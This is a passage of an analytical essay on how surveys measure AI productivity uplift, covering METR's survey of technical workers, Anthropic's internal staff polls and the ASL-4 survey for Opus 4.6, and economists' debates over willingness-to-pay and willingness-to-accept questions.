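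The three value answers were also moderately correlated, meaning that a person who gave a high answer in months tended to give a high one in copies too. People preferred different versions of the question, but METR got broadly similar results when it used only the version each person found most intuitive. So the results probably don't come mainly from people struggling with a format they disliked.

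METR could use its existing data for a stricter check, but has not yet done so. It asked people how they divide their working time and how much they use AI for each activity, and their answers limit how much uplift they can plausibly claim. Suppose someone uses AI for a tenth of their working hours and reports a value uplift of 3x. If they choose their tasks sensibly, their uplift in value can't exceed their uplift on the tasks they now do, so AI would have to make that tenth of their work at least 21 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 21 = 3). If they also say that AI helps only a little with that work, at least one of their answers is wrong.

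### High and low answers

Value gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, worked at startups, or used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People who spent less time coding reported smaller gains, as the Financial Times points out, so the results should not be applied to office work in general. These patterns could reflect real gains that are largest where AI is most useful, but they could also reflect enthusiasm, since people who are excited about AI tend to use it heavily and to think highly of what it does for them.

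METR's own staff gave lower value answers than any other group in the survey. METR suggests four possible explanations:

- They know that developers in its 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped, and have corrected their own answers towards the truth.
- They know about that result and have corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work from the other respondents.
- They are less able to move to work where AI would add a great deal of value.

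METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, what people have read about uplift affects the uplift they report, and two people with identical gains can give different answers. If one of the others is right, the staff really do gain less, and their answers are not evidence about anyone else's accuracy.

Differences in response rates may also partly explain why METR's staff gave lower answers. Few of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's staff took part at a much higher rate, so their results probably leave out fewer unenthusiastic people.

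Other evidence on METR's staff is just as hard to interpret. METR had a language model estimate time savings from staff members' Claude Code transcripts and asked several of those staff for their own estimates, which were all lower than the model's. METR took this as a sign that the model overstated how long the work would take by hand. But the staff's estimates could also have been lower because they had learned to distrust their own sense of speed.

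Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case. It found public work that two of them had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because what they described did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

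This is decent evidence that very high answers are unreliable, but it has little bearing on the medians, because removing seven people, only 2% of the sample, would barely change them. METR also checked only people who might have claimed too much, so it would not have noticed anyone who claimed too little, and it admits that reviewers' own biases can easily affect this kind of review. METR concludes that averages this high are not implausible, but that people might have given lower numbers if they had thought about the questions for longer. Many of them complained that the survey was tiring.

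Respondents may also be poorly placed to judge the value of their work. The newsletter's other writer cites a report by Faros, a software development platform, which used activity data from 22,000 developers. They were producing more code and starting more projects, but the time spent on review and testing had risen substantially, and production incidents had tripled compared with a baseline of low AI use. A developer who finishes twice as many changes could sincerely report twice the value without counting the hours colleagues spend checking them. METR's definition does not resolve this, because it refers to "you, your team or your leadership", who may disagree about the value.

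### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose AI makes a programmer's work 1.2 times as valuable, but she believes it doubles the value. She will say that without AI, last month's work would have taken her two months, her team would have needed two of her, and she would have produced half the value. The answers agree because they all come from the same belief, but they are all wrong. Comparing them tests how well she can express that belief in different units, but not whether it is true.

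Correlations across people have the same limitation. If every respondent reported twice their true uplift, those with the largest gains would still give the largest answers, and the correlations would be just as strong. METR notes that respondents could have guessed that it would compare their answers and made them match, so some of the agreement may not even reflect a shared belief.

Disagreement between a person's answers is more informative than agreement. When a person gives 8x to one question and 2x to an equivalent one, at least one of the answers must be wrong, but a person whose answers agree may still be far off. METR says it has little means of testing whether respondents' perceptions match reality. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published the same month as the survey results, is sceptical that people are well calibrated when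 they answer surveys about AI's effect on their work.

The median of 1.3x for March 2025 shows that agreement between estimates can be misleading. METR points out that it is consistent with its 2025 trial, in which developers also believed that AI had given them an uplift of roughly that size. Those developers mostly kept to tasks they would have done anyway, so their gains in speed and value should have been about the same. The two groups were asked a year apart and in different ways, and they gave nearly the same answer for the same period, but METR had timed the developers in the trial and found that they were slower with AI.

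## Polls of staff inside AI companies

Anthropic has asked its own staff several times how much AI helps them. Their answers rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026, and later polls reportedly gave about 12x for the company's strongest internal model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable polls. METR's respondents worked in many different places, whereas these figures all come from people at one company who help make the product they are rating.

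### August 2025: answers in bands

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They reported an average productivity gain of 50%, or 1.5x. About half of the respondents answered posts in internal chat channels. Anthropic also messaged 207 people in 20 teams directly, and the 31% who replied made up the rest.

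Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" It offered one option for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done. Five of the six were bands from "0-20% more done in the same time" to 80–100%, and the sixth was for anything above 100%. Because six options described a gain and only one a loss, respondents may have taken a gain to be the normal answer. Psychologists have found this effect with other answer scales.

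The open-ended top band affects the average more directly. About 14% of respondents reported gains above 100%, a band that includes both someone at 2.1x and someone at 10x. To calculate a mean, an analyst has to assign a value to that band. If the analyst used 110% but the band's true average was 300%, the overall average gain would be about 77%, not 50%.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the productivity question, staff rated how Claude changed the time they spent and the volume of their output on 11 kinds of task. The form gave lines of code, documents and plots as examples of output volume. Someone who has just considered how much more code she writes will probably think of productivity as volume too, and the phrase "more done in the same time" makes this more likely.

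Output volume also counts lower-value tasks in full. Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would have done otherwise, such as interactive dashboards, extra documentation and experiments not worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so these tasks made up roughly 16% of everything they did. If the tasks were all worthless, a 50% increase in output would mean only about 26% more useful work. They presumably had some value, so the gain in useful work would be between about 26% and 50%, if staff were right about how much they got done.

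Respondents also recalled a gain of 20% for a year earlier. Anthropic described the changes in usage and productivity as "a 2-3x increase", which correctly describes the growth in the productivity gain, since the current 50% is 2.5 times the earlier 20%. But going from 1.2x to 1.5x means people got only 25% more done than the year before.

The survey's first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledged that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic recommended collecting such answers anonymously in future. It also noted that people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to reply, and that memories of the previous year may be unreliable.

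### Smaller surveys for new models

Anthropic's next figures came from much smaller surveys for its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes one such internal survey. On the forum LessWrong, *wunan's Shortform* describes a card, probably this one, as reporting a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among power users. Its writer suspected that these numbers were inflated.

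The rise from 1.5x does not necessarily mean that the newer model helped people more, because the sample had changed. In August, Anthropic had used the term "power users" for the 14% who reported gains above 100%. If it had surveyed only those people, the median would have been above 2x with the older models.

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of its February *System Card* (2026). *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes estimates of productivity uplift ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. These are equivalent to factors of 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x and a median of 2x. If the earlier figures were for Opus 4.5, the median was the same for the newer Opus 4.6 and the mean was lower.

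A mean of 16 answers depends heavily on one or two people. If only one person answered 700%, removing that answer lowers the mean from 2.52x to about 2.15x. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but with 16 people it depends entirely on the two middle answers.

### Framing in the Opus 4.6 survey

Uplift was a secondary subject of the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic privately shared the questions with METR, which found several features that could have made the model look less capable than staff thought it was.

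The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger precautions, and according to its opening line, the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening line could have made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, and that the table's label could have anchored them on a low estimate. It did not think mentioning the survey's purpose was wrong.

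METR rated these as minor issues and was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic wanted to show the risk was very low, but even if all 16 people had chosen the lowest option, each could have believed the chance was close to 50%.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted them by direct message to clarify what they had meant. It said they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that staff might feel more pressure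 to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a question about a hypothetical replacement with hypothetical tools is easy to misread. But people who chose the lowest option could have misread it too, and Anthropic did not check with them. Following up only on high answers can bias the result even if every correction is right. If two of the five high answers and two of the 11 low answers were mistakes, correcting all four would leave five high answers, while correcting only the high ones would leave three.

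The reported result was also slightly wrong. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

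METR proposed several fixes:

- Add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.

Anthropic could also follow up with a random selection of respondents, whatever they had answered.

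METR also warned that a question about replacing staff, even if better worded, could miss a large uplift. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, research could become much faster without being fully automated.

METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The survey's flaws did not lead Anthropic to a wrong conclusion, but the same survey might have given equally reassuring results for a more dangerous model.

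Selective follow-up also makes it harder to compare models. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold one. The published number of people who took the possibility seriously therefore rose from none of 16 for Opus 4.6 to five of 18 for Mythos Preview, although five people in each survey had initially done so.

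### Mythos Preview and the figure of 4x

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was around four times what they could have produced with no AI models at all. The model's system card, apparently describing the same poll, gives a geometric mean of about 4x relative to "zero AI assistance" and adds that answers varied widely.

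This poll improved on the system card surveys by having far more respondents, and on the August form by stating the baseline. Anthropic also used statistics that a few extreme answers can't distort much. For answers of 2x, 4x and 8x, the median and the geometric mean are both 4x, while the ordinary mean is 4.7x. But the poll asked about output, so work that nobody would have done without AI could still count in full.

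People may also overrate a model when it is new, because they notice the tasks that go much faster before they notice the ones that now hold them up. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. The company looked into each claim and found a real contribution, but it was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had focused on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated. This is still good evidence that informed staff can be too enthusiastic about a new model, which would raise their answers to a poll.

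Anthropic said it took the 4x seriously and that the figure was consistent with its own experience of the model. It also estimated that this uplift had less than doubled the pace of AI progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's rule of thumb, under which a 4x uplift already makes progress 2.1 times as fast. For a doubling to require 40x, the exponent on researchers' output would have to be about 0.19 instead of 0.55, and a 4x uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

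An exponent that low would fit an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on a podcast in February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 survey, that coding models were giving a total speedup of 15–20%. Applying an exponent of 0.19 to that survey's mean of 2.52x gives 1.19x. Either Anthropic believes that extra research output contributes much less to progress than Greenblatt thinks it does, or its leaders do not take the polls as literal measures of total output. A forecaster who combined Anthropic's 4x with Greenblatt's exponent would conclude that the company had already passed its threshold of doubling the pace of progress, but Anthropic denied having passed it.

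### From 1.5x to 12x

| Date and model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Extra work done in the same time, in bands | Mean 1.5x |
| Late 2025, probably Opus 4.5 | Power users | Productivity uplift | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity uplift | Median 2x, mean 2.52x |
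| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output compared with no access to AI models | Median about 4x |

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic reportedly includes polls in which staff put their uplift with the strongest internal model at about 12x. Anthropic's redactions make the assessment hard for outsiders to check, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations.

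The estimates of 1.5x, 4x and 12x come from different groups of people answering different questions, so their close fit to a single curve is no reason to trust it. Going from 1.5x to 12x in about 14 months takes three doublings, or roughly one every five months, and the March 2026 estimate of 4x falls almost exactly on that curve. Extending the curve would give nearly 50x by August 2027.

Changes in the surveys could explain much of the early rise. In METR's survey of technical workers, the same people gave a median of 3x for speed and as little as 1.4x for value, so changing the question alone can double the result. The increase from 1.5x to 4x is only somewhat larger, a factor of 2.7. The August 2025 form also couldn't have recorded an uplift of 12x, because everyone above 2x had to choose the same top band.

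The surveys that used one wording throughout found much slower growth. Anthropic's staff recalled their uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x in the year to August 2025, and METR's respondents recalled theirs rising from 1.3x to 2x in the year to March 2026. Doubling every five months would multiply uplift by more than five in a year. But these comparisons rely on memory, and both cover periods before most respondents could have had much experience with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so they don't rule out much faster growth since then.

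The known effects of wording are too small to explain an eightfold rise on their own. Anthropic's staff almost certainly feel that AI helps them much more than it did in August 2025, and some of that must reflect better models. It is less likely that their total output is 12 times what it would be without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 12x would make AI progress nearly four times as fast as with no AI, while METR's main estimate is about twice the pace of 2024 and 2025. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the baselines differ and a recent internal model may not yet have affected the progress METR measured. But 12x could also be a fair estimate of the uplift on the tasks for which staff use the model most.

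Anthropic could easily make later polls comparable. Whenever it changed the wording, it could give half the respondents the old question and half the new one, which would show how much of any change in the answers came from the wording. It could also ask about the previous model in the same poll. If the 130 people who reported 4x with Mythos Preview had also given a figure for Opus 4.6, the ratio between the two answers would have been better evidence of improvement than a comparison with 16 people surveyed the month before.

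## Asking what people would accept to give up AI

To estimate how much AI multiplied their output, Anthropic's staff had to imagine doing the same work without it, which they had never done. An indifference question instead has respondents consider a trade, such as giving up AI tools for a month in return for money.

This question has some advantages. People are used to weighing money against convenience, as when they compare job offers. The sum they name should reflect everything AI does for them, including better results and less drudgery. If the academic doesn't care much about her website, it should add little to her sum. An interviewer can also carry out the trade by taking away the tools and paying the money, whereas nobody can rerun last month without AI.

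Economists distinguish between willingness to accept, the least compensation someone would take to give something up, and willingness to pay, the most they would pay to get or keep it. Since the 1960s, economists have valued things that have no market price, such as clean lakes, by asking people hypothetical questions about money. They have disputed this method, called contingent valuation, for most of that time.

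### From salary to uplift

In METR's survey of technical workers, the median answer to an indifference question was 29% of salary for one month of AI tools.

To turn that share into an uplift factor, suppose a researcher earns exactly the value of what she produces. If AI multiplies that value by U, a month without AI would cut her output and her pay to 1/U of their usual level. She would lose a share 1 − 1/U of her salary, so that is the most she should give up to keep the tools. If she names a share w, her uplift is

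U = 1/(1 − w).

| Share of a month's salary | Implied value uplift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11x |
| 29% | 1.41x |
| 50% | 2x |
| 67% | 3x |
| 75% | 4x |
| 92% | 12x |

The result, 1.41x, is almost the same as the survey's lowest median for value, 1.4x. To match the highest median, 2x, the median participant would have had to give up half a month's pay. METR thinks the money answers are broadly consistent with the others on average, but considers the evidence weak. The main weakness is that the formula assumes the researcher bears the whole loss.

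Almost no employee bears the full loss of output from giving up AI. Her salary stays the same if she has a slow month, and her employer loses the output. Suppose she bears only a share c of the loss, through a smaller bonus, slower promotion or longer hours. The formula becomes U = 1/(1 − w/c). If c is 0.5, an answer of 29% implies an uplift of 2.4x, and if c is 0.4, it implies 3.6x. If c is 0.29 or less, no uplift is large enough to explain the answer. Nobody knows c for METR's respondents, so the same 29% is compatible with almost any uplift above 1.41x.

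The same trade is compatible with lower uplift too, because people will pay for things other than output. If AI spares a developer some tedious work without making her more productive, she might give up 10% of her salary to keep it even though her uplift is 1x. Some developers refuse to work without AI even for pay. Trades also depend on what people believe about their productivity, so the developers in METR's 2025 trial might well have paid to keep tools that were slowing them down.

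How long people go without AI also matters. Someone who gives it up for only a month can postpone the tasks that suit it, so they lose less than a twelfth of what they would lose in a year. But the month may fall in the middle of a project, while their colleagues still have the tools, and that would increase the loss.

METR also mentions that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money. A well-paid engineer with savings could give up half of one month's salary without much hardship, but a PhD student may be unable to, however much AI helps her research.

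The salary figures are another source of error. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated each participant's base pay from their employer and location, and METR has only partly checked the estimates. If someone would give up $2,900 and the model put her monthly salary at $10,000, the implied uplift is 1.41x. If her salary was really $12,500, the share she would give up falls from 29% to 23%, and the uplift falls to 1.30x. Base pay also leaves out company stock, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies, and it means little for founders who pay themselves almost nothing.

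METR warns that the agreement between averages hides a lot of variation between participants, and a median can look sensible even when many of the individual answers do not. For example, some people would have paid more than 100% of their estimated wage, which the formula could not justify even for an infinite uplift.

### Paying or accepting

It is also unclear whether the 29% measures willingness to accept, the least people would take to go without AI, or willingness to pay, the most they would give up to keep it. METR uses the first term but describes the result as a sacrifice people would make to keep AI. One of its data checks suggests that the question was about compensation, because it looked for answers so large that people could hardly pay them. METR gave respondents a penalty point if their answer was at least five times their salary, and another at 20 times.

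The difference matters because the two amounts are often far apart. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) compares them in 201 experiments from 45 studies. In a typical experiment, some people receive a coffee mug and say what they would sell it for, while others say what they would pay for one. Across all the experiments, the amount people would accept was on average 7.17 times the amount they would pay, and the median ratio was 2.60. The ratio was highest for public goods and for health and safety, lower for ordinary goods such as mugs, and lowest for things close to money.

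The gap persisted when real money was involved. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference between real and hypothetical experiments, and they found higher ratios of willingness to accept to willingness to pay when the method gave people a reason to answer truthfully. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found lower ratios with such methods. It put the overall ratio at 3.28 and found a smaller gap when people had experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials.

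If the median ratio of 2.60 applies to AI, the uplift estimate depends heavily on the question's wording. If 29% is what people would accept to give up the tools, they would pay only about 11% to keep them, which converts to 1.13x. If 29% is instead what they would pay, they would demand about 75% to give the tools up, or 4.1x. The true ratio for AI tools is probably lower, because they are private goods that technical workers use every day and sometimes buy for themselves, but a ratio of 1.5 still gives a range of 1.24x to 1.77x.

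The gap between what people would accept to give up AI and what they would pay to keep it may widen as they come to depend on it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains that standard theory predicts a larger gap when people gain or lose a fixed quantity of something that is harder to replace with things money can buy. A programmer who uses AI for the occasional script can easily write it herself. One who supervises a dozen agents cannot buy a replacement for them, so she might demand far more to give them up than she could pay to keep them. A rise in willingness to accept over several years could therefore exaggerate the rise in uplift.

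In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) say that the choice between asking what people would pay and what compensation they would accept should depend on what people regard as their normal situation and what they feel entitled to. Most technical workers already have AI, so it is more natural to ask what compensation they would accept for losing it. But Johnston and colleagues note that people more often reject the premise of such questions, and that questions about paying usually work better in practice.

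Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a survey about training in AI tools. The survey asked workers whose employers did not offer such training what percentage of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that did. It asked workers who already had access to training what raise they would need to take a job without it. Those without access would give up 11.4% on average, but the median was zero, so the average makes training look valuable to a typical worker even though at least half of them would give up nothing for it. Training differs from access to AI, and most of these workers have little in common with METR's respondents, but their answers show how skewed such data can be.

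Percentages of salary cause a further problem when a survey asks both what people would give up to get AI and what they would accept to go without it, because the same uplift produces different percentages. Suppose AI gives a worker a 2x uplift in output and her pay doubles too. If she earns $5,000 a month without AI, she should be willing to give up as much as $5,000 a month to get it, or 100% of her current salary. If she already has AI and earns $10,000 a month, she should need $5,000 a month to go without it, or 50%.

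### Hypothetical money

None of METR's respondents had to give up any salary. Economists test for hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few studies found much larger ratios, including one of 25 to 1.

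These comparisons all concern willingness to pay, and much less is known about willingness to accept. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, analysed 29 experimental studies and concluded that the bias was larger when people said what they would accept. Murphy and colleagues found that this conclusion rested on only eight observations. Two of these had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others, and both came from a single study that used different methods to get the hypothetical and real amounts.

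In 1979, Bishop and Heberlein offered hunters cash to give up their goose-hunting permits. Johnston and colleagues report that hunters who answered hypothetically asked for about 60% more than those who could actually sell.

If METR's respondents exaggerated as much as the goose hunters, their true figure is about 18% of salary, or an uplift of 1.22x. With the median ratio of 1.35, it is 21%, or 1.27x. Neither correction is reliable, though, because the bias depends on the amount. In Murphy and colleagues' model, people who said they would pay $10 would really pay about that much, but people who said $32.50 would pay only about half of it. The largest hypothetical amount in their data was $301, while 29% of a month's salary is often thousands of dollars. Schmidt and Bijmolt analysed 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and also found more bias for expensive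 products.

The exaggeration may come mostly from people who would really pay nothing. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment on donations to protect two rivers in Montana. Far more people said they would donate than did so when they had the chance, but those who donated gave about as much as the hypothetical donors had said they would. If the same is true of AI, the right correction would be to change some people's answers to zero and leave the rest alone, rather than divide every answer by the same number.

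People can also have reasons to answer untruthfully. Carson argues that respondents try to influence whatever decision they think the survey will affect. They exaggerate their interest in a product not yet on sale to make its launch more likely, and understate their interest in one they can already buy in the hope of a lower price. Staff who think their employer is reviewing its AI budget would have a reason to name a high figure, since they won't have to pay it. Apart from METR's own staff, the respondents to its survey had little to gain from answering untruthfully, because METR had no control over their tools or salaries, but they also had little reason to think hard about their answers.

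### Birds and months

Critics of contingent valuation are most troubled by answers that barely change when the thing being valued becomes much larger. Desvousges and colleagues asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They asked one group about 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and a third about 200,000. All three groups said they would pay about the same on average. Arrow and colleagues thought each extra bird could reasonably be worth somewhat less than the last, but found it hard to see why the extra birds should be worth nothing.

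Carson points out that each group also read what share of the bird population the loss represented: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Someone concerned with the population's survival could reasonably treat all three as the same small loss. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people would pay substantially more to prevent the larger one. Carson had earlier found 30 comparisons in which answers rose with the amount of the good on offer. In two large surveys, about pollution off Los Angeles and mining in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.

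Insensitivity to scope would be a serious problem for tracking uplift. If people name a sum based on how much they like AI, it might stay at 29% of salary while the tools become far better, or rise because AI has become more fashionable. Averaging more answers would not help, because they would all reflect how much people like AI instead of how much uplift it gives them.

A survey designer could test for this cheaply by asking different respondents about different losses. Some would be asked about losing AI for a week and others about losing it for three months. Respondents should ask for substantially more money for the longer loss, though not necessarily in exact proportion to its length. Others would be asked about losing only the newest model and keeping last year's, and they should ask for much less than people who would lose all AI. If these two groups ask for about the same amount,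 a forecaster can learn very little about uplift from their answers.

### The dispute over contingent valuation

Much of this research grew out of a lawsuit over the oil that the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey, which Carson worked on, that valued the harm to the American public at about $3 billion. Exxon sponsored its own research, which concluded overall that such surveys were unreliable, and the economist Jerry Hausman edited the resulting book. NOAA, the US agency responsible for the oceans, then asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge whether such surveys were reliable.

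The panel concluded that a well-run survey could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point in court, but not to settle a case. Its advice was deliberately cautious. Arrow and colleagues accepted that compensation was the right concept for damage already done, but they recommended asking what people would pay because they expected people to name unrealistically high sums as compensation. They wanted respondents to vote yes or no on a stated price, and interviewers to remind them of their limited budgets and of the alternatives. They still expected hypothetical answers to be too high, but saw no mechanical way to correct them.

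Two decades later, Hausman and Carson still disagreed. In "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless", Hausman (2012) argued that research since then had not eliminated insensitivity to scope, hypothetical bias, or the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. He believes that respondents often have no stable preferences and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He proposes an adding-up test, in which people's value for two things together should equal their value for the first plus their value for the second once they have the first. Until surveys routinely pass this test, he would give them no weight in public decisions, and he thinks having no number is better than having a bad one.

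Carson, whose essay has the subtitle "A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available", replies that having no number often means treating a loss as worth nothing. He thinks experiments in which people are told their answers are purely hypothetical are weak evidence about careful surveys, in which respondents believe that a government will act on the results and make them pay. With colleagues, he compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing site. Across 616 comparisons, the survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. He acknowledges that this average may be unreliable, because studies are more likely to be published if the two values are either close or very far apart. He also notes that students failed an adding-up test even for familiar goods, coffee and pizza. *From Hopeless to Curious?*, a 2013 reply to Hausman,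 argues only that it is too early to dismiss the method, not that Carson's side has won.

Both arguments apply differently to AI tools. Carson's case is strongest for goods like remote wilderness, which people can value without showing it in their behaviour. The value of AI does show in behaviour, since companies buy it and experimenters can take it away, so a forecaster can reject the survey figure without assuming that AI is worth nothing. But Hausman's claim that people invent their answers is less convincing when they use the product all day. METR's respondents presumably know that they want to keep AI, though they are less likely to know whether it is worth 10% or 40% of their salary to them.

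The adding-up test would need to account for overlap between tools. A programmer might give up 60% of her salary to keep her laptop, 50% to keep the internet and 29% to keep AI. These answers add up to 139%, but they are not irrational. She cannot use AI without a laptop and a connection, so she would lose much of the same work whichever of the three she gave up. To test her consistency, an interviewer would have to ask about losing AI alone, then about losing the other two once AI was gone, and compare the sum with her answer for losing all three at once.

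### Making the loss real

In two studies of Facebook, researchers carried out the trade. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered American users a stated sum to give up Facebook for a month. The sum varied by person, and the researchers told participants that they would carry out the choice of about one in 200. The median user needed about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

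In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers set a price that participants did not know in advance. Anyone whose minimum was below the price left Facebook and received the full price, and everyone else kept their account. This procedure rewarded honesty, because exaggerating could not raise the payment and might lose someone a deal they would have liked. The median minimum was about $100. Afterwards, people who had spent four weeks without Facebook wanted less money to stay off it than people who had not.

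Even with real stakes, the second figure is at least twice the first, for the same service over nearly the same period. The studies differed in their participants, dates and formats, so their results don't show which difference matters most. A twofold error would be large for AI, because doubling an answer from 25% to 50% of salary raises the implied uplift from 1.33x to 2x.

Facebook is also an easier case because people use it for their own benefit and are reasonably good judges of whether they enjoy it. The value of AI at work depends on how much a person produces, which they can misjudge, and most of that value goes to someone else. Paying people to give up AI would show how much they want it, but they could want it badly for reasons that have little to do with output.

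### METR's proposed redesign

METR suggests three changes to its question: taking AI away from some respondents for a month, asking employers what they would accept, and asking about other tools for comparison.

Taking AI away would deal with hypothetical bias, but only if the chance of it happening isn't too small. Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered truthfully only if the payment was binding and their answers had more than a weak chance of affecting the outcome. A one-in-200 chance of losing AI might be too small to make people answer truthfully, and a higher chance would be expensive. Paying 25 people $2,900 each would cost $72,500, more than the roughly $49,000 that METR paid all its respondents to fill in the survey.

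The trade would also be hard to enforce. Experimenters can check whether a Facebook account is active, but someone who has agreed to give up AI could still use it in a search engine, in a code editor or on a colleague's computer. Employers would also have to agree to lose a month of AI-assisted work, and those with the most to lose would be the most likely to refuse. If enough people did take part, the experimenters could record what they produced during the month, which would be much better evidence of uplift than the price they had agreed to.

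A yes-or-no question would be an improvement even if nobody actually had to give up AI. METR's respondents could apparently name any amount, a format that Johnston and colleagues say has lost favour partly because so many people answer with zero or something absurdly high. They prefer to offer one choice between the present situation and an alternative, such as "Would you work next month without AI for an extra $2,000?", with different sums for different people. Murphy and colleagues found less hypothetical bias with such choices. But a yes or no gives much less information than an amount. Arrow and colleagues calculate that 1,000 answers to one yes-or-no question give a margin of error of about three percentage points. For 349 people, it would be about five, and larger once the survey divides them among several sums.

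Asking about other tools would help reveal exaggeration. METR mentions the internet and calendar software as possible comparisons. If people would give up 29% of their salary for AI and 25% for a calendar, the 29% is probably not a serious estimate. It looks more credible if they would give up only 2% for the calendar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made comparisons like this for consumers, who wanted a median of about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year and $8,400 to go without email. Such comparisons can rank tools by importance even if everyone exaggerates, but they can't produce an uplift factor unless someone has measured the uplift from one of the other tools.

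### What an employer would trade

Asking employers is the most important of METR's changes, because employers bear most of the loss. It also requires a new formula for converting answers into uplift, because employers normally hope to get more from a researcher than they pay her. If her output is worth twice her salary with AI and half as much without it, her employer loses a full month's salary for each month she goes without AI. The employer should then answer 100%, which means an uplift of 2x, although she could not justify that answer herself under the original formula. If her output with AI is worth five times her salary, the same answer means an uplift of only 1.25x. So the employer has to estimate the value of her work as well as the loss from going without AI, and nobody knows that value with any precision for research that may not pay off for years.

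Managers may not be well informed about the gains either. METR hopes that managers and staff who study productivity will give less biased answers, since they already make decisions about spending on AI. But if a manager learns about AI's benefits from enthusiastic staff, the manager's dollar estimate will reflect the staff's mistakes.

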